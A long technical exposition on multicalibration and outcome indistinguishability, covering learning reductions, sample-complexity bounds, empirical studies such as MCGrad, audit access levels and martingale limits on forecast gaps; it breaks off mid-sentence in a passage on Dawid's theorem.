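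Let $c_S(x)$ be 1 on the subset $S$ and −1 elsewhere, and let every case have a label $\ell$ between −1 and 1. Whenever some subset in the class satisfies $\mathbb{E}[c_S(x)\,\ell]>\rho$, a weak agnostic learner with parameters $\rho\ge\tau>0$ returns a function $h$, with values between −1 and 1, such that $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,\ell]>\tau$. The learner is agnostic because this guarantee does not require that a subset in the class produced the labels. It is weak because $\tau$ may be much smaller than $\rho$, so $h$ only has to do noticeably better than guessing.

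Such a learner can find errors in a predictor. Choose a forecast value $v$, label every case that has this forecast with half its error, $(y-v)/2$, and label all other cases 0. Suppose the forecast $v$ is already right on average over the whole population, which one shift can ensure. Since $c_S=2\cdot\mathbf{1}_S-1$,

$$\mathbb{E}[c_S\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{S_v}(y-v)\bigr]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}(y-v)\bigr]=md.$$

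A large error on $S_v$ therefore means that $c_S$ is correlated with the labels, or with the reversed labels if $d$ is negative. The learner may return a function $h$ that doesn't match any subset in the class. But moving the forecasts a small step in the direction of $h$ still reduces their distance from $p^*$ by an amount of order $\tau^2$, so the proof that the algorithm stops remains valid.

The reduction also works in the opposite direction. To learn any set of labels agnostically, one can train a predictor that is multicalibrated for them and return the sign of each forecast. If a large subset correlates with the labels, the forecasts on that subset must follow the average label there, so their signs correlate with the labels too. Agnostic learning is known to be hard for many natural classes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under cryptographic assumptions, any multicalibration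 algorithm needs worst-case time that grows at least as a fixed power of the number of subsets. Practical methods use search procedures such as fitting decision trees, which usually work well but are not guaranteed to find every violation.

For some classes of subsets, measuring the error of a finished predictor is harder than training a multicalibrated one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, considers algorithms that can access the class only through a standard optimisation routine, which takes weighted cases and returns the subset that fits the weights best. The size-weighted error sums absolute values, so a search has to allow for both positive and negative errors, and with $k$ forecast values there are $2^k$ combinations of signs to try. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the error is NP-hard for some classes on which the routine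 runs fast.

A regulator who wants to check a company's model can avoid this problem by testing for swap multicalibration, a stricter requirement that allows a different subset at each forecast value. The search then splits into $k$ separate searches, and $2k$ calls to the routine are enough. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error shows that the ordinary error is also low, but a high swap error does not prove that the ordinary error is high.

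### How many cases a learner needs

Theorists compare algorithms by how fast the required sample grows as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the size-weighted error shrinks. Calibration alone requires a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, because an estimate of the overall average is enough. Until recently nobody knew the corresponding rate for multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts earlier guarantees to this measure and gets $1/\varepsilon^7$ for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. For some later algorithms designed for other error measures, the converted guarantees require larger samples, of order $1/\varepsilon^8$ and $1/\varepsilon^{10}$.

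In the same paper, from April 2026, Collina, Liu, Noarov and Roth settled the question by proving that a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^3$ is both necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. The result applies when the number of subsets may grow as some power of $1/\varepsilon$. If the number is fixed at $k$, the required sample is only of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, with a constant factor that grows as $2^k$. This is because the subsets define at most $2^k$ cells, and a learner can estimate the average outcome in each cell separately.

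The hard case for the lower bound is the row of about $m = 1/\varepsilon$ kinds of cases with stepwise rising probabilities, where a short list of subsets forces a predictor to be close to $p^*$. The learner must estimate about $1/\varepsilon$ probabilities, each to within about $\varepsilon$, and each estimate takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. This rough count gives a total of about $1/\varepsilon^3$ observations, which explains the exponent in the bound.

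Ignoring constants and logarithms, a tolerance of 0.01 requires about a million cases, compared with 10,000 for calibration alone. Small subsets require many more cases because the measure weights each subset's error by its size. To guarantee an ECE of at most 0.05 on a subset with 5% of the population, the tolerance must be 0.0025, which requires about 64 million cases. These figures are for the worst possible distribution, and far fewer cases may be enough for an easier one.

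The algorithm that attains this rate produces a randomised predictor. It runs a sequential forecasting method through the sample, then picks one of the resulting forecasting rules at random for each new case. Two identical patients, or the same patient on two visits, can therefore receive different forecasts. Two months later, *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) showed that a deterministic predictor can reach the same rate. The best earlier deterministic result corresponded to about $1/\varepsilon^6$.

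Drawing the random forecasts once and keeping them can make a calibrated predictor miscalibrated. Noarov and Roth describe a population with two equally common kinds of cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. For the first kind, a randomised predictor forecasts 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3. For the second kind, these probabilities are swapped. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome is 1 in exactly a third of the cases with forecast 1/3 and two thirds of those with forecast 2/3. But if each kind must keep a single one of these two forecasts, the ECE is at least 1/6.

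If every kind of case is very rare, the errors from fixing the random choices average out, and if a kind is very common, the learner can estimate its probability directly. At the target sample size, though, a kind that makes up between about $\varepsilon^3$ and $\varepsilon$ of the population is too common for the errors to average out and too rare for direct estimation. Noarov and Roth's learner uses part of the sample to compute a confidence interval for each kind's probability and allows only forecasts near that interval. The more often a kind appears, the narrower its interval and the less its forecast can vary at random, so fixing the random choices does little harm at any frequency.

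Their method works through the whole list of subsets, or through a finite list that approximates an infinite class. In October 2026, Okoroafor studied the case where the class is too large to list and the learner has to use the optimisation routine. Let $d$ be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its subsets can divide in every possible way. Okoroafor's algorithm needs a sample of order $d/\varepsilon^3$, whereas earlier algorithms of this type needed $1/\varepsilon^7$ or more. A learner that can go through a list needs only about $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$. Okoroafor proves that, for a wide range of $d$, no learner limited to a reasonable number of calls to the routine can avoid needing the extra data.

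### Low-degree multicalibration

Full multicalibration is expensive partly because it checks every forecast value separately, and each check needs enough cases with that forecast. The hierarchy of Gopalan and colleagues replaces these checks with a few averages over the whole subset. Degree-$k$ multicalibration requires

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,p(x)^j\,(y-p(x))\bigr]\approx0\qquad\text{for } j=0,1,\dots,k-1$$

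on every $S$ in the class. Degree 1 is multiaccuracy, and degree 2 adds the condition that rules out overconfidence.

Degree 2 already guarantees a good squared error. Let $c(x)$ be the indicator of a subset in the class, used as a crude predictor, and assume that the class also contains the whole population. If the degree-2 conditions hold exactly, $p-p^*$ averages zero when multiplied by either $c$ or $p$, so the cross term vanishes in

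$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[(c-p^*)^2]&=\mathbb{E}[(c-p)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(c-p)(p-p^*)]+\mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2]\\
&=\mathbb{E}[(c-p)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2].
\end{aligned}$$

The predictor is therefore at least as close to $p^*$ as $c$ is. The same proof works for any weighted sum of such indicators, so the guarantee covers a large family of simple models.

In the four-cell example with "A equals B" included, degree 2 is enough to make every forecast equal the true probability. Everyone in that subset has a true probability of 0.2, so the forecasts there must average 0.2 and their squares must average $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. Their variance is therefore zero, so they all equal 0.2. Subtracting these conditions from the ones for the whole population shows, in the same way, that the forecasts for everyone else equal 0.8.

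Low-degree multicalibration saves the most data when there are more than two possible outcomes. A forecast then consists of several probabilities, and the number of forecasts to check for full multicalibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues show that the sample required for low-degree multicalibration grows only polynomially. But errors at different forecast values can still cancel in the averages, so the event may not happen in 30% of the cases where a degree-2 predictor forecasts 30%.

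### Evidence from real data

Ordinary training already removes many of the errors that multicalibration targets. Correcting forecasts by $d$ on a fraction $m$ of cases lowers the Brier score by $md^2$, so fixing large errors on large subsets improves the score substantially. Suppose that no such correction could lower a model's Brier score by more than 0.0001. Its forecasts are then off by at most 0.05 on average in any cell that contains 4% of the cases, but they could be off by about 0.32 in a cell that contains 0.1%. This bound does not apply to subsets that the model is too simple to represent, because training cannot make those corrections.

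In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (NeurIPS 2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested how much post-processing helps. They compared models before and after multicalibration on tabular, image and language data, using models from decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. Models that were well calibrated overall after ordinary training also tended to be fairly well multicalibrated, and post-processing improved them little. It helped models that were initially poorly calibrated and could help large image and language models. Standard methods that correct only overall calibration sometimes achieved much of the same improvement.

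Industrial results published since then are more favourable to post-processing. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of production models. The paper argues that companies had rarely adopted multicalibration because existing methods required engineers to list the subsets by hand, ran slowly on large datasets and could make a model worse. With MCGrad, engineers specify only which features matter. The method fits gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

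MCGrad fits decision trees that take the existing model's forecast as an additional feature. A branch can therefore select a cell such as adults in one country whose forecast lies between 0.2 and 0.3, which is the kind of cell a multicalibration check examines. Fitting the trees corrects the errors in such cells, but the corrected forecasts group the cases into new cells, which have their own errors. MCGrad therefore repeats the fit, using the new forecasts as the additional feature, until the logarithmic score on held-out data stops improving. If the first round brings no improvement, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

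In randomised comparisons on live traffic, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling recalibrates a model by fitting a single curve to its scores. On another Meta platform, with more than 120 models, MCGrad improved the logarithmic score for 88.7% of them and ECE for 86.0%. These are Meta's figures for its own method. They show that the corrections often improve forecasts overall, but they do not measure the remaining error on individual subsets.

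That error is harder to measure because the worst result among many subsets may be due to chance. Tax and colleagues therefore divide each subset's calibration error by the standard deviation expected if the forecasts were right. An error of 0.05 is clear evidence of miscalibration if it equals 20 standard deviations, but it may be noise if it equals two. On their benchmark datasets, MCGrad improved both predictive performance and the multicalibration measure built on this ratio.

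The smallest subsets remain a problem. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) took three standard datasets, on income, criminal reoffending and bank marketing, and grouped people who had the same value on every recorded feature. Most groups were very small. In the income data, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A decision tree, a neural network and a post-processor designed for a form of multicalibration all made predictions that contradicted the data for a substantial proportion of subgroups.

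Part of this failure comes from requiring a yes-or-no prediction. O'Neill and Costello describe 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the outcome. Neither "yes" for all of them nor "no" for all of them fits the evidence, and their own classifier declines to answer. A probability forecast of 0.5 would fit perfectly. But probability forecasts are also problematic for very small groups. If none of three people had the outcome, the observed rate is zero, but a Bayesian who starts with no preference among the possible probabilities would estimate 20%. With none of 100, the estimate is about 1%. A multicalibration algorithm that skips small cells would leave the forecast for the three people unchanged, whether it was 5% or 30%.

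## What is outcome indistinguishability?

A multicalibration algorithm stops when it finds no subset on which the forecasts are noticeably wrong. We can also state the goal without mentioning subsets. Suppose we replace each case's real outcome with a random one that is 1 with the forecast probability. If the forecasts are good, someone who examines the cases should not be able to tell that we did this. Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona formally defined this idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. In their example, a medical board audits a program that estimates five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the program's forecasts, and the program meets the criterion if the board cannot tell which it received.

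The idea comes from cryptography. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program, given a sample, outputs 1 noticeably more often for one source than for the other. The sources may still be very different. For example, a generator may stretch a random 128-bit key into a million-bit string. It can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, but if the generator is good, no efficient program can tell its strings from a million coin flips.

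### The definition

Write $\tilde y$ for the simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability $p(x)$. A test $T$ receives a case, an outcome and possibly the forecast, and outputs 0 or 1. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) for a class of tests, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every test in the class satisfies

$$\Bigl|\Pr\bigl[T(x,y,p(x))=1\bigr]-\Pr\bigl[T(x,\tilde y,p(x))=1\bigr]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

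The left-hand side is the test's advantage. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so an output of 1 is neither good nor bad for the forecaster.

A predictor can meet this criterion even if its forecast is wrong for every individual. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient procedure can determine from the files which half a patient belongs to. A forecast of 0.5 for every patient would be off by 0.5 each time. But no efficient test can distinguish the real outcomes from coin flips, and no forecaster with limited computing power could do noticeably better.

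### What determines a test's advantage

For yes-or-no outcomes, a short calculation gives the advantage of any test. Given $x$, the real outcome is 1 with probability $p^*(x)$, so the test outputs 1 with probability

$$p^*(x)\,T(x,1,p)+(1-p^*(x))\,T(x,0,p).$$

For the simulated outcome, $p(x)$ replaces $p^*(x)$. Subtracting one expression from the other and averaging over cases, we get

$$\text{advantage}=\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,(T(x,1,p)-T(x,0,p))\,(p^*(x)-p(x))\,\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

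The first factor is 0 when the test gives the same output for both outcomes, 1 when it outputs 1 only for the outcome 1, and −1 when it outputs 1 only for the outcome 0. A test therefore assigns each case a weight of 1, 0 or −1, and its advantage is the absolute value of the average weighted error.

In the four-cell example, a simple test detects the constant forecast of 0.5. The test outputs 1 when the outcome is 1 and feature A equals feature B. The features are equal for half of the population, and the true probability in that half is 0.2, so the test outputs 1 for 10% of real cases. With outcomes simulated from the forecast, it outputs 1 for 25% of cases, so its advantage is 0.15.

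A better test also uses the other half of the population. It outputs 1 when a person's outcome is the more likely one for them, which is 0 if A equals B and 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 for 80% of real cases but only 50% of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.3. This equals the mean distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, and no test can have a larger advantage because the weights never exceed 1 in absolute value.

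If every test is allowed, the largest advantage equals this mean distance, because one of the tests gives weight 1 wherever the forecast is too low and −1 wherever it is too high. A smaller class of tests sets a weaker standard, which can be useful when data are scarce. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts whether the road ahead of a car is obstructed. Missing a parked vehicle is much worse than missing some leaves. If the tests concentrate on large obstructions, a predictor with a mean distance of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 may be preferable to one with 0.1 for both.

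The amount of data needed depends on the tests. The algorithm in *Outcome Indistinguishability* needs a sample of order $\log N/\varepsilon^4$ for $N$ tests, ignoring smaller factors. Hu and colleagues replaced $\log N$ with the fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. This dimension can be finite even when the class of tests is infinite. They also proved that the sample size must depend on this dimension for any learner if the true probabilities may follow any pattern.

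### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration as tests

Tests that cannot see the forecast correspond to multiaccuracy. For a subset $S$, let the test output 1 when the case is in $S$ and the outcome is 1. Its weight is 1 on $S$ and 0 elsewhere, so its advantage is

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,(p^*(x)-p(x))]\,\bigr|,$$

which is exactly the size-weighted bias on $S$. Conversely, take any test that cannot see the forecast. Let $S_1$ be the set of cases for which it outputs 1 when the outcome is 1, and $S_0$ the set for which it outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. Its weight is $\mathbf{1}_{S_1}-\mathbf{1}_{S_0}$, so a predictor with a bias of at most $\alpha$ on both sets keeps the test's advantage to at most $2\alpha$. Deciding whether a case belongs to one of these sets takes about as much computation as running the test, so efficient tests correspond to efficiently identifiable subsets.

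Tests that see the forecast can also check calibration. In the four-cell example, the reversed forecast, which swaps 0.2 and 0.8, has no bias on any single-feature subset. But a test that outputs 1 when the forecast is 0.8 and the outcome is 1 will output 1 for 10% of real cases and 40% of simulated ones.

A single test can add up the calibration errors on a subset $S$. At each forecast value $v$, the test has weight 1 on $S$ if the forecast is too low on average for cases in $S$, and −1 if it is too high. Its advantage is the ECE on $S$ multiplied by the subset's share of the population. The size-weighted multicalibration error is therefore the largest advantage of any test that uses one subset in the class, with a weight of 1 or −1 on it at each forecast value.

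The equivalence also holds for the original definition of multicalibration, but with different tolerances. *Outcome Indistinguishability* rounds the forecasts to $m$ values and shows that OI with tolerance $\alpha^2\gamma/m$ guarantees $\alpha$-multicalibration on subsets that make up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $m=20$, no test may have an advantage above 0.0000125. The tolerance must be this small because the original definition checks cells as small as 0.025% of the population, and an error of 0.05 in such a cell changes a test's average by only 0.0000125. In the other direction, multicalibration with tolerance $\varepsilon/4$ guarantees OI with tolerance $\varepsilon$, but each test requires up to $2m$ subsets, one for every combination of outcome and forecast value.

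These extra subsets are necessary because a test can examine a different subset at each forecast value. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) show how much difference this makes in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*. Their example is an $m \times m$ grid of equally common cases. In row $k$, the outcome is 1 in the first $k$ cells and 0 in the others, and the forecast is $k/m$ for the whole row. The forecasts are calibrated overall. For each $k$, the class contains a subset made up of the first $k$ cells of row $k$. The forecast is too low on every subset except the last, but no subset holds more than $1/m$ of the cases, so each subset's size-weighted error shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

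A test that chooses its subset according to the forecast can check all the rows together. When the forecast is $k/m$, the test outputs 1 if the case is in the $k$th subset and the outcome is 1, or if the case is outside that subset and the outcome is 0. It always outputs 1 on real outcomes but often outputs 0 on simulated ones, and its advantage approaches 1/3 on a large grid. Dwork and colleagues call the stricter requirement that rules out such an advantage strict multicalibration, which is closely related to swap multicalibration.

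### How much of the predictor a test may see

The medical board might receive only files and outcomes, or it might also see the forecast in each file. With more access, it could run the program on other patients or read its code. *Outcome Indistinguishability* defines a level of OI for each kind of access and bounds the size of a predictor that meets that level. In the table, $s$ is the size of the largest test in logic gates, $q$ is the number of forecasts a test can request, and $d$ is the number of bits that describe a case.

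| Access | What the test sees besides the case and outcome | Sufficient predictor size |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | order $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sample | The forecast for this case | order $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Oracle | Forecasts for any $q$ cases it chooses | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code | The program that computes the forecasts | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the true probabilities are. The last row covers tests whose size may grow as a fixed power of $d$ and of the program's length. Tests of a fixed size can use little of the code, so a predictor of size on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$ is again enough.

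The same algorithm gives all four bounds. It works like the multicalibration algorithm, but looks for a test with an advantage above $\varepsilon$ instead of a miscalibrated subset. If the signed difference between the test's averages on real and simulated cases is $\Delta$, the algorithm adds $\Delta/2$ times the test's weight to each forecast and keeps the result between 0 and 1. By the advantage identity, this reduces the mean squared distance from $p^*$ by at least

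$$\Delta\cdot\Delta-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}=\frac{3\Delta^2}{4}\ge\frac{3\varepsilon^2}{4}.$$

Starting from a forecast of 0.5 for everyone, the algorithm can therefore make at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or 33 when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

How much each correction enlarges the predictor depends on the test's access. With sample access, the test needs only the old forecast for the case at hand, which the predictor has already computed. With oracle access, it may also need the old forecasts for $q$ other cases. The new predictor runs the test twice, once for each outcome, so it may contain up to $2q+1$ copies of the old one. With $q=10$ and 33 corrections, the copying alone can multiply the size by more than $10^{43}$.

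Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting cliques is as hard as researchers believe. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and counting cliques of $k$ points appears to become much harder as $k$ grows. The proof in *Outcome Indistinguishability* divides the cases into blocks, where the outcomes in each block depend on counts of slightly larger cliques than those in the block before. A test can check an outcome quickly by querying the predictor on cases in the previous block. Every test is fast, but a predictor that passes them all must solve the hardest block. Under the hardness assumption, no predictor can do this with a size that is a fixed power of the tests' size and $1/\varepsilon$.

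Dwork and her co-authors conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software, such as the tools American courts use, should at least be able to query it. Their proof shows that queries can expose errors that equally fast tests with sample access would miss, but it uses outcomes constructed for the proof, so it does not show how much a typical audit would gain. The advantage also requires queries that depend on the case being examined. If an auditor makes every query beforehand and keeps only a short summary of the answers, a larger class of sample-access tests, with one test for each possible summary, can detect the same errors.

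### Several cases and other kinds of outcome

A test that looks at many cases can turn a small advantage into a large one. In the four-cell example, people have their more likely outcome 80% of the time, but 50% of the time if we simulate outcomes with the constant forecast. Given 100 cases, a test can output 1 when at least 65 have the more likely outcome. This almost always happens with real outcomes and almost never with simulated ones, so the advantage rises from 0.3 to more than 0.99.

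Using $m$ cases instead of one can increase a test's advantage by at most a factor of $m$. Suppose we replace $m$ real outcomes with simulated ones, one at a time. If the test's advantage over all $m$ cases is $\varepsilon$, at least one replacement must change the test's probability of outputting 1 by $\varepsilon/m$ or more. We can then build a single-case test that puts its case in that position and fills the others with real or simulated cases. If all such single-case tests have an advantage of at most 0.001, no test of 100 cases can have an advantage above 0.1.

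For outcomes such as the number of days a patient spends in hospital, a single probability is not enough to simulate an outcome. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first considers predictors that give a full probability distribution for each patient. The definition of OI applies directly to these predictors, and the paper proves that a learner can achieve OI when the outcomes come from a large finite set, although this can take a lot of computation. Assuming, for example, a normal distribution and predicting its mean and variance takes less computation. But if the real stays are far from normal, some efficient test will always distinguish them from simulated ones.

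A predictor may also report a mean and variance without assuming any particular distribution. Many distributions then fit each report, so one must be chosen for the simulation. Under the criterion Dwork and colleagues call existential OI, at least one choice of distributions matching the reports must pass every test. A weaker version, oblivious OI, allows only tests whose chance of outputting 1 depends on the distribution of stays solely through its mean and variance. Different tests may then need different choices of distributions, and no single choice has to pass them all.

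Oblivious OI is equivalent to multicalibration for quantities whose value for a pool of patients is the average of the patients' individual values. The mean has this property, and so does the variance among patients with the same predicted mean, as in the earlier work on multicalibrated variances.

Dwork and colleagues show that this step is necessary. If the tests don't use the predicted mean, a predictor that gives everyone a variance of 0 can satisfy even existential OI. For example, suppose the predictor assigns each patient a fixed length of stay, chosen at random. No patient's simulated stay varies, but across many patients the stays look random. A test that uses the predicted mean could distinguish the simulated stays from the real ones, because the simulated stays always equal the mean and the real ones do not.

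### Pseudorandomness and graph regularity

In cryptography, a pseudorandom generator uses a fixed rule to produce strings that look random. OI reverses this by using random outcomes to imitate real ones, which may follow a complicated fixed rule. The patients whose fate is certain but hidden are an example.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues connect multiaccuracy to the leakage simulation lemma, a result from cryptography. Suppose that a few bits about a secret leak. If an efficient program could have produced fake bits that no test can distinguish from the real ones, the leak does not threaten the secret. A multiaccurate predictor produces such fakes, with the case as the secret and the outcome as the leaked bit. Dwork and colleagues use a known lower bound on the size of programs that produce the fakes to show that no small predictor can fool all tests of polynomial size, even though a pseudorandom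 generator can fool tests larger than itself.

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration also have parallels in graph theory. In a large network, each case can be a pair of points, with outcome 1 if a link joins them. If we divide the points into a few groups, we can forecast the chance of a link between two points from the groups they belong to. A regularity lemma guarantees that, for some such division, the links look random in a specified sense. Dwork and colleagues match multiaccuracy to Frieze and Kannan's weak version, which requires the forecast number of links between any two sets of points to be approximately right. Strict multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's stronger lemma. Ordinary multicalibration lies between the two and led them to define a new kind of regularity.

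### Unrefuted probabilities

If a predictor satisfies OI, no test in the class can use the outcomes to refute the probabilities it assigns to individuals. *Outcome Indistinguishability* compares such a predictor to a scientific hypothesis that has survived every attempt to falsify it. The probabilities can still be wrong. In the four-cell example, the constant forecast passes every test based on the single-feature subsets, as do the true probabilities. The paper acknowledges that its positive results can also be bad news, because they show that a learner can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose.

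A stronger requirement would compare the forecasts with the true probabilities directly, but nobody can run such a test because nobody observes $p^*(x)$. The test would receive the real outcome together with either $p^*(x)$ or $p(x)$, and must be unable to distinguish the two cases. If every true probability is 0 or 1, one simple test is enough to force the forecasts to match them. It outputs 0 with a probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the number it received. This distance is always zero for $p^*(x)$, so the test's advantage is the mean distance between $p$ and $p^*$.

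What people can do is compare two predictors. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ both pass a class of tests but disagree about many individuals, let $D$ be the set of cases where $p_1$ is higher. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_D\,(p_1-p_2)]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_D\,(p_1-p^*)]+\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_D\,(p^*-p_2)].$$

If $D$ contains half the cases and the forecasts there differ by 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.1. At least one term on the right must then be 0.05 or more, so the test for $D$ has an advantage of at least 0.05 against one of the predictors. Anyone who can run both predictors can run this test and, with enough outcomes, find out which one fails. Two predictors can therefore pass the same tests and give widely different forecasts only if the class does not include the test for $D$.

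New features can also refute a predictor. Except for identical twins, a genome identifies a person uniquely, but it does not determine whether that person will repay a loan. A predictor that uses only genomes could pass every possible test on them and then fail a test that also uses the applicants' incomes. The learner can use that test to correct the forecasts. Each correction lowers the expected Brier score by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$, whichever features the test used. The score starts at 0.25 if the initial forecast is 0.5 for everyone, so at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections are possible, however many features people add.

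## What does indistinguishability mean for forecasts made over time?

The definition of outcome indistinguishability assumes that cases come independently from one fixed distribution. Daily weather doesn't fit this assumption, because wet days tend to follow wet days and climates change. The forecaster's position also differs because, as Dawid remarked, a weather forecaster learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next, rather than issuing the whole year's forecasts in advance.

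### The protocol and the gap

In each round $t=1,\dots,T$, the forecaster sees the features $x_t$, announces a forecast $p_t$ and then learns the outcome $y_t$. The features may include everything that happened in earlier rounds, and an adversary may choose both the features and the outcomes. If the forecaster picks $p_t$ at random, the adversary may know the probability of each forecast but must choose $y_t$ without knowing which forecast was drawn.

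As in the batch setting, only a test's weight $a(x,p)$ matters, which is its output for the outcome 1 minus its output for the outcome 0. In round $t$, the test's output on the real outcome exceeds its expected output on a simulated one by $a(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. The gap of the test is the size of the total:

$$\mathrm{gap}(a)=\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T}a(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|$$

The weights can be any numbers between −1 and 1. If a test gives weight 1 to some rounds and 0 to the rest, its gap is the difference between the number of events the forecasts implied for those rounds and the number that occurred.

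This formula uses the record of the $T$ rounds in place of the true probability $p^*(x)$ and a distribution. For this reason, *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) puts the word "truth" in quotation marks. Collina and colleagues describe the criterion as OI on the empirical distribution, which weights each round equally. A small gap therefore shows that the forecasts fit the past rounds, but it guarantees nothing about the next one.

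The size-weighted multicalibration error can also be computed from the record. It is the largest gap, divided by $T$, of any test that puts weight 1 or −1 on one subset at each forecast value.

### Choosing which rounds to check

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, call a method of selecting rounds a checking rule. A rule can use features, such as the season or whether the day's number is odd. It can also use past outcomes, for example by selecting every day that follows a wet one. Their example is a sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 without end, with a forecast of 0.5 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, five rules give these results:

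| Rounds selected | Number | Events implied | Events observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Odd | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Even | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| After a 0 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| After two 0s | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

The pattern is very simple, but one has to look back two rounds to find it.

Rules can also select rounds by the forecast, such as all those with a forecast between 20% and 30%. Ordinary calibration uses only rules of this kind. Foster and Vohra combine the two kinds by taking a rule based on past outcomes and splitting the rounds it selects by forecast. One can then check, for instance, whether rain follows a 30% forecast as often after a wet day as after a dry one.

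In *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues add rules that use a rival's forecasts. If a rival model forecasts 80% on certain days and the forecaster's own average on those days is 50%, the outcomes on those days show which was closer. In the notation above, past outcomes and rival forecasts are part of $x_t$.

### The gap that honest forecasts leave

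Even a forecaster who reports the true conditional probability in every round will rarely have a gap of exactly zero. To find out how large the gap should be, we fix a test in advance and let $Z_t=a(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. The weight and the forecast are set before the outcome is known, and $y_t$ has mean $p_t$ given the past and the current case. So $Z_t$ has conditional mean zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

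Mathematicians call a running total of such terms a martingale. It behaves like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The gambler can raise or lower the stake after seeing how earlier bets turned out, but cannot make the next bet favourable.

The expected square of the total is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_t Z_t\Bigr)^2\Bigr]&=\sum_t\mathbb{E}[Z_t^2]+2\sum_{s<t}\mathbb{E}[Z_sZ_t]\\
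&=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(x_t,p_t)^2\,p_t(1-p_t)\bigr]\le\frac T4.
\end{aligned}$$

The products $Z_sZ_t$ average zero because $Z_s$ is already known by round $t$, and $Z_t$ averages zero given what is known then. The final step holds because no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value and $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4. So the typical gap is at most $\sqrt T/2$. For $T=10{,}000$ this is 50, or 0.005 per round. Fair coin flips reach this limit, since the number of heads in 10,000 flips has a standard deviation of 50.

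On the 2,500 rounds that follow two 0s, an honest forecaster's typical gap would be at most 25. The constant forecast has a gap of 1,250, which is too large to be due to chance.

Honest forecasts also pass long lists of tests. By a standard inequality for martingales, due to Azuma and Hoeffding, an honest forecaster's largest gap on $N$ tests is, with a probability of at least 95%, no more than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln(40N)}.$$

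For 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 136 for one test, 230 for a thousand tests and 296 for a million. Multicalibration on 100 subsets with 20 forecast values corresponds to about 105 million tests, which raises the limit to 333, or an error of 0.033 per round.

These limits do not protect a forecaster if a critic selects the days after seeing the outcomes, or if the list contains every possible set of days. If a fair coin decides whether it rains on each of 10,000 days and the forecast is always 50%, one of the $2^{10{,}000}$ sets will contain exactly the wet days, with a gap of about 2,500.

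### Dawid's theorem

Dawid's 1982 theorem, about days selected without looking ahead, uses the same argument but with the forecaster's own probabilities. A forecaster is coherent if all their forecasts come from a single probability distribution. If that distribution were correct, the forecasts would be the true conditional probabilities, so a coherent forecaster must be certain in advance of passing any check on days selected this way in the long run.

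To prove this, Dawid divides the error on each selected day by the number of days selected so far. The squares of these divisors make the variances shrink quickly, and their total is at most

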